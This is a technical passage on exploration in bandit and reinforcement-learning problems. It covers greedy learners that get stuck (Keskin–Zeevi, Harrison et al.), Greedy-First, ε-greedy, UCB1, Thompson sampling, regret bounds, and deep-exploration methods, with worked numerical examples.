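In the two-option example, the learner stops getting information about B all at once. With a continuous action, such as a dose or a price, the information can instead fade away gradually. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, study a controller that chooses a number $x$ and observes

$$y = \theta x + \text{noise}$$

The true sensitivity $\theta$ is 2.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The controller starts with $x = 1$. After each observation, it re-estimates $\theta$ by least squares and sets the next $x$ to its estimate minus 1. Using the true $\theta$, it would choose $x = 1.5$ every time.

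In 2,000 simulated runs of 10,000 periods, the estimate settled at 1 instead of 2.5 in 20% of runs. In those same runs, it was still close to 1 after 30,000 periods. When the estimate is 1, the controller chooses $x = 0$, and $y$ is then pure noise regardless of $\theta$.

The least-squares estimate after $t$ periods shows why a run gets stuck:

$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \frac{\sum x_s y_s}{\sum x_s^2} = \theta + \frac{\sum x_s \varepsilon_s}{J_t}, \qquad J_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} x_s^2$$

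Here $\varepsilon_s$ is the noise in period $s$, and $J_t$ measures the information accumulated so far. Suppose the first noise term is −1.4. Then $y = 1.1$, the estimate is 1.1, and the next control is only 0.1. Even if the second observation had no noise, the estimate would rise only to 1.114, because a control of 0.1 adds 0.01 to an information total of 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 requires $J = 900$, which takes 400 periods at the correct control of 1.5 but about 90,000 at a control of 0.1.

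Keskin and Zeevi prove that each run has one of two outcomes. If $J_t$ grows without limit, the noise averages out and the estimate converges to the truth. If $J_t$ stays bounded, the controls must shrink towards zero, since otherwise their squares would add up to infinity, and the estimate therefore approaches 1, the uninformative estimate at which the control is zero. For a broad class of control rules, the second outcome has a positive probability whenever the truth differs from 1.

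A monitor that checks only whether the estimate has stopped moving would miss the failed runs, but logging $J_t$ would reveal them. The same problem could arise in the paper's example of a physician who already knows the average response to a standard dose and adjusts the dose according to how sensitive patients seem to be. If the adjustments shrink to nothing, every patient gets the standard dose, and the records no longer contain any evidence about sensitivity.

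A change in the true $\theta$ may not free a stuck controller, because the controller can't detect the change at $x = 0$. When Keskin and Zeevi moved $\theta$ slowly up from 2.5 to 4.5 and back, the estimate still settled at 1 in 20% of runs. The controller does escape if $\theta$ keeps moving away from 1 faster than a critical rate.

Outside knowledge is a more dependable remedy. If the designer knows that $\theta$ is at least 1.5 and restricts the estimates to that range, the control never falls below 0.5. Every period then adds at least 0.25 to $J_t$, and the estimate converges to the true value with probability 1. Keskin and Zeevi also show that a greedy controller can avoid the trap without deliberate experiments by fitting its estimate to a suitably chosen window of data instead of the whole record.

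### When it is rational to stop short of the truth

The discovery of incomplete learning surprised researchers. In 1976 T. W. Anderson and John Taylor published simulations in which repeated estimation and control seemed to find the true parameter values, and they conjectured that it always would. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins disproved the conjecture in 1982 with an example in which the controls could converge to the edge of their permitted range, as Keskin and Zeevi recount.

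Economists have shown that a learner can fail to find the best action even when it takes the value of information fully into account. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices and values future revenue, but less than present revenue. Even the optimal policy for this seller has a positive probability of never identifying the best price. McLennan (1984) showed that this can also happen when the seller can charge any price in a range.

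*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives a pair of demand curves simple enough to work through by hand. A seller quotes each customer a price $p$ between 0.5 and 1.5 for a product that costs nothing to make. The probability of a sale is either $1.4 - 0.9p$ (the steep curve) or $0.8 - 0.3p$ (the flat curve), and the seller doesn't know which. The best price is about 0.78 on the steep curve and 1.33 on the flat one. The curves cross at a price of 1, where the probability of a sale is one half on both, so sales at that price don't help the seller learn which curve is right.

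Suppose the seller always charges the price with the highest expected revenue on the next sale. If it thinks the flat curve has a probability of 2/3, that price is exactly 1, and it will hold the same belief forever. If it starts from even odds, it charges 0.92 and then adjusts. As its belief in the flat curve rises towards 2/3, the price approaches 1 and each sale moves the belief less, so the belief never jumps past 2/3. It therefore ends up at either 0 or 2/3. A Bayesian's belief doesn't change on average, so the average end point must equal the starting point of 1/2:

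$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times P(\text{stuck}) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(\text{stuck}) = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

If the flat curve is true, the seller always gets stuck, because evidence can't drive the probability the seller assigns to the true curve to zero. If the steep curve is true, the seller gets stuck half the time. Being stuck costs about 6% of revenue in the first case and 8% in the second. Harrison and colleagues modify this policy in two ways, and either change keeps the seller's total expected loss below a fixed limit however many customers arrive. In their analysis, this works because the seller keeps to prices at which the two curves predict clearly different sales.

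That seller ignores the future. One who cares about it could test a price of 1.1 once, which lowers expected revenue from that customer from 0.5 to 0.495. A sale raises the belief in the flat curve from 2/3 to 0.696 and a refusal lowers it to 0.642, and either way the seller can then choose a slightly better price. This adds about 0.00013 in expected revenue per later customer, so the test takes nearly 40 customers to pay for itself. If the seller values each sale at 97.5% of the one before, all future sales together are worth 39 present ones and the test roughly breaks even, while a more impatient seller would lose money on the test.

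A smaller test doesn't help, because the cost and the benefit both shrink with the square of the price change. A bolder test, such as charging 1.5 once, does help, since it costs 0.125 but pays for itself after about 22 customers. Further learning after the test would shorten these times, so the true threshold for patience is lower than calculated here. There is still a threshold, though, and a sufficiently impatient seller is right to stop.

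Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, extend the result to any finite number of hypotheses. They show that when greedy behaviour can lead to such a trap, so can optimal behaviour, provided the learner discounts the future heavily enough. Near the trap, the size of each change in belief is proportional to the belief's remaining distance from the trap. Suppose one observation halves the distance and another increases it by half. After one of each, the distance is $0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$ of what it was, so equal numbers of steps in both directions bring the belief closer to the trap. A very patient learner generally shouldn't choose a nearly uninformative action at all, so in McLennan's two-curve problem its best price jumps from one side of the crossing point to the other.

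Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, show under general conditions that a far-sighted learner's beliefs converge to some limit, and that the optimal policy leads to complete learning in some problems but not in others. For someone building a system, whether the learner will find the best action is a separate question from whether finding it is worth the reward lost to exploration. The second depends heavily on the discount rate. A hospital that gives next year's patients the same weight as today's has much less reason to stop exploring early than a shop that may close in a month.

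### When ordinary decisions provide enough information

Greedy policies often do well in practice, and the reason is usually that something other than curiosity keeps their actions varied.

**Varied contexts.** A system that chooses for many different people may find that each option looks best for some of them. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, make this precise for rewards that are linear in a person's features $X$, with a separate set of coefficients for each option. Their condition, *covariate diversity*, requires a constant $\lambda_0 > 0$ such that for every direction $u$,

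$$\lambda_{\min}\!\left(\mathbb{E}\left[XX^\top \mathbf{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\right]\right) \ge \lambda_0$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}$ equals 1 for people for whom one option looks better, where $u$ is the difference between the two options' estimated coefficients. The smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, measures how much these people vary in the direction where they vary least. However wrong the current estimates are, each option must still go to people varied enough to correct them.

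Suppose patients are described by one number $x$, which is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and each of two treatments has a benefit equal to a coefficient times $x$. If the estimated coefficients differ, one treatment looks better for patients at 1 and the other for patients at −1, so both keep getting patients. But if each treatment also has an unknown baseline benefit that is the same for everyone, one treatment can look better for all patients, and the other gets none. Covariate diversity therefore rules out an unknown baseline. This is a severe restriction, because most applied models include a baseline, and options A and B above had only a baseline.

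Bastani and colleagues prove that, with two options and covariate diversity (plus standard technical conditions), the greedy policy's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, the best rate any algorithm can achieve. In their simulations, the greedy policy had the lowest regret when covariate diversity held. When they added a baseline, its average regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds because it failed permanently in some runs.

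Results on real data were mixed but mostly favourable to the greedy policy. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti, Agarwal and Langford in which a greedy policy beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. In their own tests, the greedy policy did well on brain-wave and eye-movement data but got stuck on a dataset of fetal heart recordings. On records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner, it had the lowest regret of all the methods, although it never gave anyone a high dose. Very few patients needed a high dose, and the score counted every wrong dose equally, so this failure barely affected the result. If wrong doses for these patients were more harmful than other mistakes, the greedy policy would have done badly. A low average regret is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned what to do for a small group.

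Raghavan and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion in a different setting, where all options share one set of coefficients, so trying one option also gives information about the others. They assume that each option's features include a little random variation. Under this assumption, a greedy policy that updates in small batches nearly matches the best average regret that any algorithm could achieve on the same problem. They prove this by showing that the greedy policy's data can be used to simulate a run of any other algorithm, slowed down by some factor. The guarantee weakens as the random variation gets smaller.

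**Informative past data.** A seller with old sales records may already have the variation it needs. Bu, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2019), in *Online Pricing with Offline Data*, work out how much such records help when demand is a straight line in price. Let $n$ be the number of past sales records, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of past prices, $\delta$ the distance between the average past price and the best price, and $T$ the number of periods to come. Leaving out constants, logarithms and one unusual case, the lowest achievable regret is the smaller of

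$$\sqrt{T} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{T}{n\sigma^2 + \min(n, T)\,\delta^2}$$

With $T = 10{,}000$ and no records, the regret is on the order of 100. A thousand records at a single price 0.5 away from the best one reduce it to about 40. If the recorded prices instead vary around that price with a standard deviation of 0.5, the regret falls to about 20. A thousand records at a single price only 0.05 from the best one don't reduce it at all, because finding the slope of a line takes two well-separated prices. When the old price is far from the best one, moving towards the best price also supplies the second point, whereas a seller who is already close has to move away from the best price to learn the slope.

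These rates describe the best possible algorithm, not the greedy one, although Bu and colleagues also identify conditions under which a greedy policy is optimal. The formula's denominator is the useful part for a practitioner because it shows that the number of old records is of little use unless one also knows how much the prices varied.

**Changing stock.** The best price for a seat or a bouquet depends on how many are left and how much time remains to sell them. According to Mohammadi's summary in *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026), Arnoud den Boer and Bert Zwart showed in 2015 that a seller with a finite stock and repeated selling seasons can learn demand with only a slightly modified greedy policy, because the best price keeps changing as the stock runs down. The seller in the two-curve example had unlimited stock, so nothing moved its price away from 1.

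**Linear-quadratic control.** Many engineering problems have a state that responds linearly to a control, and a cost that is quadratic in both. Greedy control does well here, but it needs a small amount of added noise. Suppose the state follows

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + \text{noise}$$

and the controller always sets $u_t = -0.5x_t$. The data then reveal only $a - 0.5b$. The values $a = 1, b = 1$ and $a = 0.8, b = 0.6$ both give 0.5, so no amount of data gathered under this rule can tell them apart. Random variation in $u_t$ separates the two coefficients.

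Mania, Tu and Recht, in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, work out how much variation is needed. They prove that a greedy controller's regret (its extra cost) per period grows with the square of its estimation error, once that error is small enough. If the added noise has variance $v$, the squared error after $T$ periods is on the order of $1/(vT)$, which adds about $1/v$ to the regret over $T$ periods. The noise adds about $vT$. The two amounts are equal when $v = T^{-1/2}$, so the variance of the added noise should shrink as $t^{-1/2}$, which makes the total regret on the order of $\sqrt{T}$. After 10,000 periods, the variance is about 0.01, and the estimation error and the noise have each added about 100 to the regret, in units that depend on the system.

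An earlier analysis of a more cautious controller, designed to tolerate model errors, showed only that the performance loss grows in proportion to the error. With noise that shrank as $t^{-1/3}$, the regret was on the order of $T^{2/3}$, or about 460 on the same scale. Caution is still useful at the start. Mania and colleagues find that the greedy controller needs a more accurate model than the cautious one before anyone can guarantee that it will keep the system stable.

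### A bidder that stops bidding

A greedy policy can do well or fail completely in the same application, depending on its initial beliefs. Mohammadi simulates an online florist that sells bouquets over repeated seasons of 20 periods. In each period, the florist sets a discount and bids for an advertisement beside search results, without knowing how strongly clicks respond to its bid. If it bids nothing, it still makes sales to visitors who arrive through ordinary search results, but it learns nothing from these visits about what a paid advertisement would have brought.

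In one experiment, advertising was profitable, but the florist was initially 98% sure that clicks hardly respond to any bid it could afford. A planner acting on the florist's average estimate bid zero in every season of all 200 runs, each 1,000 seasons long. It earned \$464.9 less per season than the \$825.9 a fully informed florist would earn, a shortfall of 56%. The florist was still exactly 98% sure at the end, because nothing it observed was evidence about how clicks respond to bids.

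A small amount of randomness was enough to escape. In each period, one agent drew a possible market at random from its current beliefs and acted as if it were the true one (Thompson sampling, covered in the next section). Each draw had a 2% chance of favouring a bid, so the probability of at least one such draw in a 20-period season was $1 - 0.98^{20} = 0.33$. The expected wait was therefore 3 seasons, and the simulated average was 2.9. An agent that drew only once per season took 50.9 seasons on average.

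When the florist instead started with equal belief in every candidate market, the greedy planner's first plans already included bids, and the resulting clicks kept correcting its estimates. In a strong market it lost only \$11.4 over 500 seasons, less than the \$25.4 lost by the agent that drew every period. But averaged over all the candidate markets, the greedy planner lost \$74.0 and the sampling agent \$33.6. A good record in one market is therefore poor evidence that a greedy system is safe in another. The calibration is invented, and Mohammadi chose the 98% belief to set off the trap, so the figures don't show how often real advertisers fall into it.

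### Checking which case applies

Most of the work can happen before deployment, with a list of plausible estimates and the action the system would take under each.

1. **Compare what rival estimates predict at each action.** At a price of 1, Harrison and colleagues' two curves both predict a sale half the time, so the seller would learn nothing. At 1.1 they predict 41% and 47%, and about 280 customers would separate them by two standard errors. At 1.01 the gap is only 0.6 percentage points, and it would take about 28,000. An action can therefore be useless for learning well before it is exactly uninformative.
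2. **Ask whether anything rules out the estimates that lead to such an action.** A known minimum for the unknown quantity may be enough, as in Keskin and Zeevi's example. A designer who only *believes* the quantity is large does not have that protection.
3. **Look for people or situations that would reverse the decision.** Take the lender that refuses applicants under 25. If a high income can outweigh youth in its model, some young applicants will get loans and their repayments will test the estimated effect of age. That says something about young people on low incomes only if age has the same effect at every income, which the loans themselves can't confirm. If no income is high enough, the lender can test its rule only by exploring on purpose.
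4. **Estimate how long the answer will be useful.** The two-option example shows how to do this: multiply the loss per round by the number of rounds left and by the reduction in the chance of getting stuck, then compare the result with the cost of the trials if the doubtful option turns out to be bad.

If these checks leave the matter open, the system can start out greedy and watch its own data. Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm called *Greedy-First* that does this. For each option $i$, it keeps the matrix $\hat\Sigma_{i,t}$, the sum of $XX^\top$ over everyone who has received that option so far. After a warm-up of $t_0$ rounds, it switches to an algorithm that explores on purpose as soon as

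$$\min_i \lambda_{\min}\!\left(\hat\Sigma_{i,t}\right) < \frac{\lambda_0\, t}{4}$$

With a single feature, $\hat\Sigma_{i,t}$ is the sum of $x^2$, the same measure of information that stayed finite on the failed runs in Keskin and Zeevi's simulation. With no features, it is the number of times the learner has tried the option. The test therefore checks whether information about every option is growing in proportion to time, even in the direction with the least information.

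Since $\lambda_0$ is usually unknown, Bastani and colleagues suggest estimating it as the smallest eigenvalue of any option at the end of the warm-up, divided by $2t_0$. Suppose that this eigenvalue is 80 after a warm-up of 1,000 rounds. The estimate of $\lambda_0$ is then 0.04, and the threshold at round $t$ is $0.01t$. If the policy immediately drops the option with that eigenvalue, the eigenvalue stays at 80, and the test doesn't react until round 8,000. Whenever the dropped option is the one with the least information, the test reacts after eight times as many rounds as the warm-up took. A shorter warm-up reduces the delay but makes false alarms more likely, so the paper recommends a warm-up much longer than the number of options multiplied by the number of features.

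Greedy-First stays greedy only while the data show that the greedy policy is working, and otherwise switches to deliberate exploration. Its regret therefore grows at the best possible rate even without covariate diversity. In 1,000 simulated runs with covariate diversity, it never switched. When a baseline was added, it switched in 69 runs under one set of assumptions and 139 under another, and it had lower average regret than both the purely greedy policy and the algorithms that always explored.

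The test can't distinguish an option that the system has wrongly neglected from one that deserves neglect. If an option is worse for everyone, any good policy will choose it less and less, so Greedy-First is certain to switch to exploring eventually. The operators can then either accept the exploration or drop the option and continue with the greedy policy. On the warfarin records, the test detected that very few patients were getting the high dose, so Greedy-First started exploring, and its regret over the available patients was higher than the greedy policy's. With more patients, exploring would eventually have led to lower regret than the greedy policy, and this would happen sooner if a wrong dose did more harm to the patients who needed the high one.

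## Choosing how to explore

When a learner has to explore on purpose, the best rule for choosing what to try depends on what the learning is for. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient needs a good treatment, so the aim is to keep losses during the trial as small as possible. A cosmetics company testing several creams cares only about the one it will sell. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) uses these examples to contrast regret during the trials with *simple regret*, the amount by which the final choice falls short of the best option.

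Suppose option A pays off 60% of the time and option B 50%, and a company has 400 trials before it must choose. If it splits them evenly, it loses 20 payoffs during the test and wrongly picks B about 2% of the time. If it gives B only 60 trials, it loses 6 payoffs but wrongly picks B about 8% of the time. Bubeck and colleagues prove a general version of this conflict for three or more options: the smaller the regret a rule guarantees, the larger its simple regret may have to be. With an even split, simple regret shrinks exponentially with the number of trials, whereas with a rule that has the lowest possible regret, it can shrink only as a power of that number. The even split therefore leads to better final choices in a long test, but low-regret rules can do better in a short one, probably because they waste fewer trials on poor options.

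*Successive Rejects* is a rule built for the final choice. It divides the trials into phases, tries every surviving option equally often, and drops the worst one at the end of each phase. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), its simple regret after $n$ trials of $K$ options is on the order of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{c\,n}{H \ln K}\right), \qquad H = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

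where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between option $i$ and the best one, and $c$ is a constant. Rivals with gaps of 0.1 and 0.3 add 100 and 11 to $H$, so the close rival accounts for nearly all the difficulty.

If the aim is instead to estimate the difference between A and B accurately, each should get trials in proportion to the standard deviation of its results, regardless of which has the higher average reward. Most of the rules below aim at low regret, and a later section covers the trade-off between the two aims.

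### Rules for a repeated choice

The simplest rule, *ε-greedy*, picks an option at random with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise picks the one with the best average so far. It takes a few lines of code and gives every option a known minimum propensity. However, it never stops exploring. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it keeps picking B on at least 5% of rounds, which loses at least 0.005 payoffs a round on average.

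The obvious repair is to let $\epsilon$ shrink. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, use

$$\epsilon_t = \min\left(1, \frac{cK}{d^2 t}\right)$$

where $d$ is a lower bound on the gap between the best option and the next, and $c$ is a constant to tune. With $K = 2$, $d = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, the learner picks at random for 200 rounds, then 20% of the time at round 1,000 and 2% of the time at round 10,000. Regret then grows only with the logarithm of time, provided $c$ is large enough (their proof suggests above 5). In their experiments this rule nearly always did best when well tuned, but no single $c$ worked on all seven test problems, and performance usually fell quickly away from the best value. It also did worse when there were many poor options, because it spreads its random trials evenly over all of them.

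*Explore-then-commit* tries each option $n$ times and then keeps the winner, as in an ordinary A/B test of two web pages. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, find a near-optimal $n$ for two options whose results have a standard deviation of 1 and a known gap $\Delta$. It is $2w/\Delta^2$, rounded up, where $w$ is the solution of

$$w e^{w} = \frac{(T\Delta^2)^2}{32\pi}$$

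and $T$ is the total number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the formula gives 71 trials of each option if the gap is 0.5 and 677 if it is 0.1. The expected losses show what happens when the designer guesses the gap wrong:

| Trials of each option | Loss if the gap is 0.5 | Loss if the gap is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | 43 | 279 |
| 677 | 339 | 96 |

When the gap is unknown, no fixed $n$ is reasonable, so the learner should use the data to decide when to stop exploring. For example, it can alternate between the options until their averages differ by more than $\sqrt{4\ln(T/2n)/n}$. With $T = 10{,}000$, that threshold is 0.40 after 100 trials of each and 0.08 after 1,000. In the long run, even the best stopping rule of this kind has about twice the regret of the best rule that never commits ($4\ln T/\Delta$ versus $2\ln T/\Delta$), because a learner that has committed can't act on later disappointing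 results. Explore-then-commit still suits cases where switching back and forth is expensive.

*Upper confidence bounds* take a different approach, which is to judge each option by how good it could plausibly be. Auer and colleagues' version, *UCB1*, tries every option once and then always picks the one with the highest index

$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is option $i$'s average, $n_i$ the number of times the learner has tried it, and $t$ the total number of trials so far. Suppose that A pays off on its first trial and B does not:

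| Trials so far | A's record | A's index | B's record | B's index | Next choice and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 1 | 2.18 | 0 of 1 | 1.18 | A fails |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1.55 | 0 of 1 | 1.48 | A pays off |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 1.63 | 0 of 1 | 1.67 | B pays off |
| 5 | 2 of 3 | 1.70 | 1 of 2 | 1.77 | B |

After four trials the learner picks B, which has not yet produced a reward, because a single failure is weak evidence. A greedy learner would still be choosing A. Calculating the index doesn't require knowing the gap, only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Auer and colleagues prove that its regret after $T$ rounds is at most $8\sum_i \ln T/\Delta_i$ plus a constant. They also tested a variant that shrinks the bonus for options with steady results. It did substantially better than UCB1 in almost every experiment, but they could not prove a bound for it.

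*Thompson sampling* randomizes in proportion to belief. For options that either pay off or don't, the learner keeps two numbers for each option, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which both start at 1. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a success rate for every option from its beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(\alpha, \beta)$.
2. Choose the option with the highest draw.
3. Add 1 to that option's $\alpha$ if it paid off, or to its $\beta$ if it did not.

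*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The first has paid off 600 times in 1,000, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third 2 times in 5. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best, which is about 0.82 for the first, 0 for the second and 0.18 for the third. An ε-greedy learner would explore the second and third options equally often, although the second has almost no chance of being best.

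The system can log those probabilities as propensities, whereas UCB1, being deterministic, leaves only 0s and 1s.

Which of the two loses less depends on the problem and on tuning. Russo and colleagues simulated a service that shows a list of items and learns which ones attract clicks. Average regret over 20,000 rounds was:

| Rule | 1,000 items, 100 shown | 50 items, 10 shown |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 72 | 183 |
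| UCB1 | 1,223 | 711 |
| UCB with a tuned bonus | 115 | 160 |
| Greedy | 135 | 334 |

UCB1 did far worse than the greedy policy because it scored a list as if every item on it were as attractive as the data allowed, although the learner is very unlikely to have underestimated all 100 items at once. The tuned versions used only 5% and 10% of the standard bonus. Thompson sampling needed no tuning, but it started with an accurate prior. With a uniform prior, its regret on the larger problem rose from 72 to 82.

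Both rules try only options that might be the best, but sometimes the most informative action is one that can't be. In another of Russo and colleagues' examples, exactly one of $k$ options gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. An extra action never gives a reward above 1/2, but its reward identifies the best option. Thompson sampling never takes the extra action, so with 100 options it needs about 50 tries on average to find the best one, while taking the extra action once would be enough to identify it.

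Rules that price information directly can find such actions. *Information-directed sampling* picks the action, or the random mix of actions, with the smallest value of

$$\frac{(\text{expected regret this round})^2}{\text{expected information about which action is best}}$$

With 100 options, a guess scores 17.5 (expected regret 0.99, information 0.056 units) and the extra action scores 0.2 (expected regret 0.97, information 4.6 units). The *knowledge gradient* is a simpler rule that values a trial by how much it should improve the learner's next choice. It can undervalue options that need several trials. In the three-option example above, one more success would not raise the third option's average above the first's, so the knowledge gradient for trying it once is zero, even though several successes in a row would change the choice. These rules take more computation and need a decent model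 of what each action reveals, so they are most worthwhile when some actions reveal much more than others.

### The least regret a good rule can have

In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved a limit on how slowly regret can grow. It applies to any rule that does well on every problem of a given kind, which excludes rules such as "always pick A" that do well only by luck. Such a rule must try an inferior option at least about $\ln T/D$ times in $T$ rounds, where $D$ measures how easily data can tell the option from the best one. For options that either pay off or don't, with payoff rates $p$ and $p^*$,

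$$D = p \ln\frac{p}{p^*} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p^*}$$

For rates of 0.5 and 0.6, $D$ is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204$. Each trial of B costs 0.1, so regret must eventually grow like

$$\frac{0.1}{0.0204}\ln T \approx 4.9 \ln T$$

An option that succeeds 60% of the time will show a 50% success rate after $n$ trials with probability roughly $e^{-0.0204n}$. Giving up such an option by mistake could reduce the learner's reward in every remaining round, so the learner has to keep that probability down to about $1/T$, which takes $\ln T/0.0204$ trials.

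| | 10,000 rounds | 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Lai–Robbins formula | 45 | 56 |
| Constant 10% random exploration | 50 | 500 |
| UCB1 (rough estimate) | 88 | 173 |

The figures for random exploration leave out early losses, when the learner's averages still favor the wrong option. The UCB1 figures come from setting the two indices equal, with both averages at their true values. UCB1's proven limit is much looser, at about 740 for 10,000 rounds. Thompson sampling matches the Lai–Robbins formula in the long run. Constant exploration is competitive at 10,000 rounds but nine times worse than the Lai–Robbins formula at 100,000, so a team should know roughly how long a system will run before deciding whether to use constant exploration.

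The formula describes the limit as $T$ grows and is not a minimum for any particular $T$. At 100 rounds it gives 23, although a learner that picked B every time would lose only 10. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, show that regret at first grows almost in a straight line, while the learner can't yet tell the options apart, and becomes logarithmic only in a final phase. With many options, a real application may never reach that phase. In their simulation of Thompson sampling with six options that paid off between 0.5% and 5% of the time, regret stayed below the formula's value unless $T$ was extremely large. Seeing regret below that value therefore doesn't mean an engineer has found a mistake or a better algorithm.

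### When one action leads to the next

All of these rules treat each round as a fresh start. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 only after 20 correct moves in a row, where each move is a choice between left and right and a wrong move ends the attempt. Random moves succeed once in $2^{20}$ attempts, or about once in a million. An ε-greedy learner may do worse. In a test problem called *Deepsea*, each correct move brings a small penalty until the last one brings the reward, so the learner soon prefers the wrong move. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it then makes each correct move 5% of the time, and all 20 with a probability of about $10^{-26}$.

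What the task needs is *deep exploration*. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes this as accepting losses over a sequence of actions for the sake of information that will arrive only several steps later. Optimism is one way to get it. The learner values each action $a$ in each situation $s$ by

$$Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}} + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

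where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, $n$ the number of times the learner has tried the action there, and $\hat P$ the estimated probability of each next situation. It gives any untried action the highest value possible. Because the last term carries value backwards, an untried action at step 15 makes the first 14 moves towards it attractive as well. On the 20-move task, each failed attempt permanently rules out one wrong move. There are only 20 of them, so the learner succeeds by its 21st attempt at the latest. This assumes that it can recognise each position and that the same move always has the same effect.

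Posterior sampling, the many-step form of Thompson sampling, draws one complete model of the task from the learner's beliefs and follows the best plan for that model. Russo and colleagues illustrate it with a line of positions that has a reward at one unknown end, $N$ steps from the start. A learner that draws one model per attempt walks all the way to one end, so after one attempt it knows where the reward is. A learner that draws a new model at every step keeps changing direction and needs at least $2^N$ attempts on average. Drawing more often was better for the florist in the previous section, who could learn from a single bid, but on the line the learner has to keep to one direction before it learns anything.

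Exact posterior sampling is rarely possible with large neural networks. A common substitute is to train an *ensemble* of networks from different random starting values, then pick one at random and follow it for a whole attempt. The networks agree where there are plenty of data and disagree elsewhere, so the learner sometimes pursues a plan that only the chosen network rates highly.

Novelty bonuses are the most widely used exploration method in deep reinforcement learning. The learner gets extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and ordinary training then finds sequences of actions that lead to them. When there are too many situations to count, the learner needs an indirect measure of familiarity. *Random Network Distillation* (RND) trains one network to imitate another whose random weights stay fixed, and uses the imitation error as the bonus. This error is usually small in situations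 like those the network has trained on.

A bonus of this kind arrives only after the learner has visited a situation, so it encourages return visits but not first ones. To correct this, Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, attach the bonus to the value of an action instead of to the reward. Their method, VBE, starts with random functions $f_i(s,a)$ and trains a predictor $\hat f_i$ of each. The learner picks the action with the highest

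$$Q(s,a) + c \max_i \left|\hat f_i(s,a) - f_i(s,a)\right|$$

The error is large for an action the learner has never tried, so the bonus applies before the first try. Each predictor learns from artificial rewards of $f_i(s,a) - \gamma f_i(s',a')$, where $\gamma$ discounts the future and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action. Its error at one step therefore includes its errors at later steps, so the bonus can guide whole sequences of actions.

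Wahab and colleagues tested this on Deepsea grids with the reward removed, counting how many positions each method reached in 10,000 attempts. VBE reached all 1,275 positions on one grid, where RND and a similar bonus method quickly found about 300, then few more. An ensemble method covered the smaller grids but not the larger ones. VBE's advantage was much less clear on six Atari games, with three runs per method. It did better than the ensemble method in all six, but RND and the other bonus method each beat it slightly in some games, and no method did well at *Private Eye*. Atari games have other difficulties besides the first-visit problem, which Deepsea isolates.

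The largest recent gains come from a method that doesn't train a policy while it explores. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) run many copies of a game at once. Each copy mostly repeats one randomly chosen action, usually for 3 to 20 steps. Copies that die restart from the surviving copy with the most reward, with ties going to the one in the least familiar situation (as measured by RND error). The method works mostly because of these restarts. On the 20-move task, a learner that can save its furthest position and resume from there needs two tries per move on average, or about 40 in all, even if it moves at random.

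A second phase trains an ordinary policy on the best routes, starting near the end of each route and working backwards. The resulting average scores were far above earlier ones:

| Game | Mhammedi and Cohan | Go-Explore | RND | BYOL-Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 196,312 | 43,791 | 8,152 | about 14,500 |
| *Pitfall!* | 101,972 | 6,945 | −3 | about 16,200 |
| *Venture* | 6,436 | 2,281 | 1,859 | about 2,300 |

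Go-Explore is an earlier method that also returns to saved positions, and BYOL-Hindsight is a novelty-bonus method designed to cope with random events. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the familiarity measure, exploration on *Montezuma's Revenge* failed, so restarts alone were not enough. The comparison is limited because the older scores come from other papers and the new method was helped by treating a lost life as a dead end and by having the *Pitfall!* timer off during exploration. Training the final policy also took far more game frames than exploring did. The main restriction is that the method needs restarts, which are easy in a simulator but unavailable to a lender, a hospital or most physical robots.

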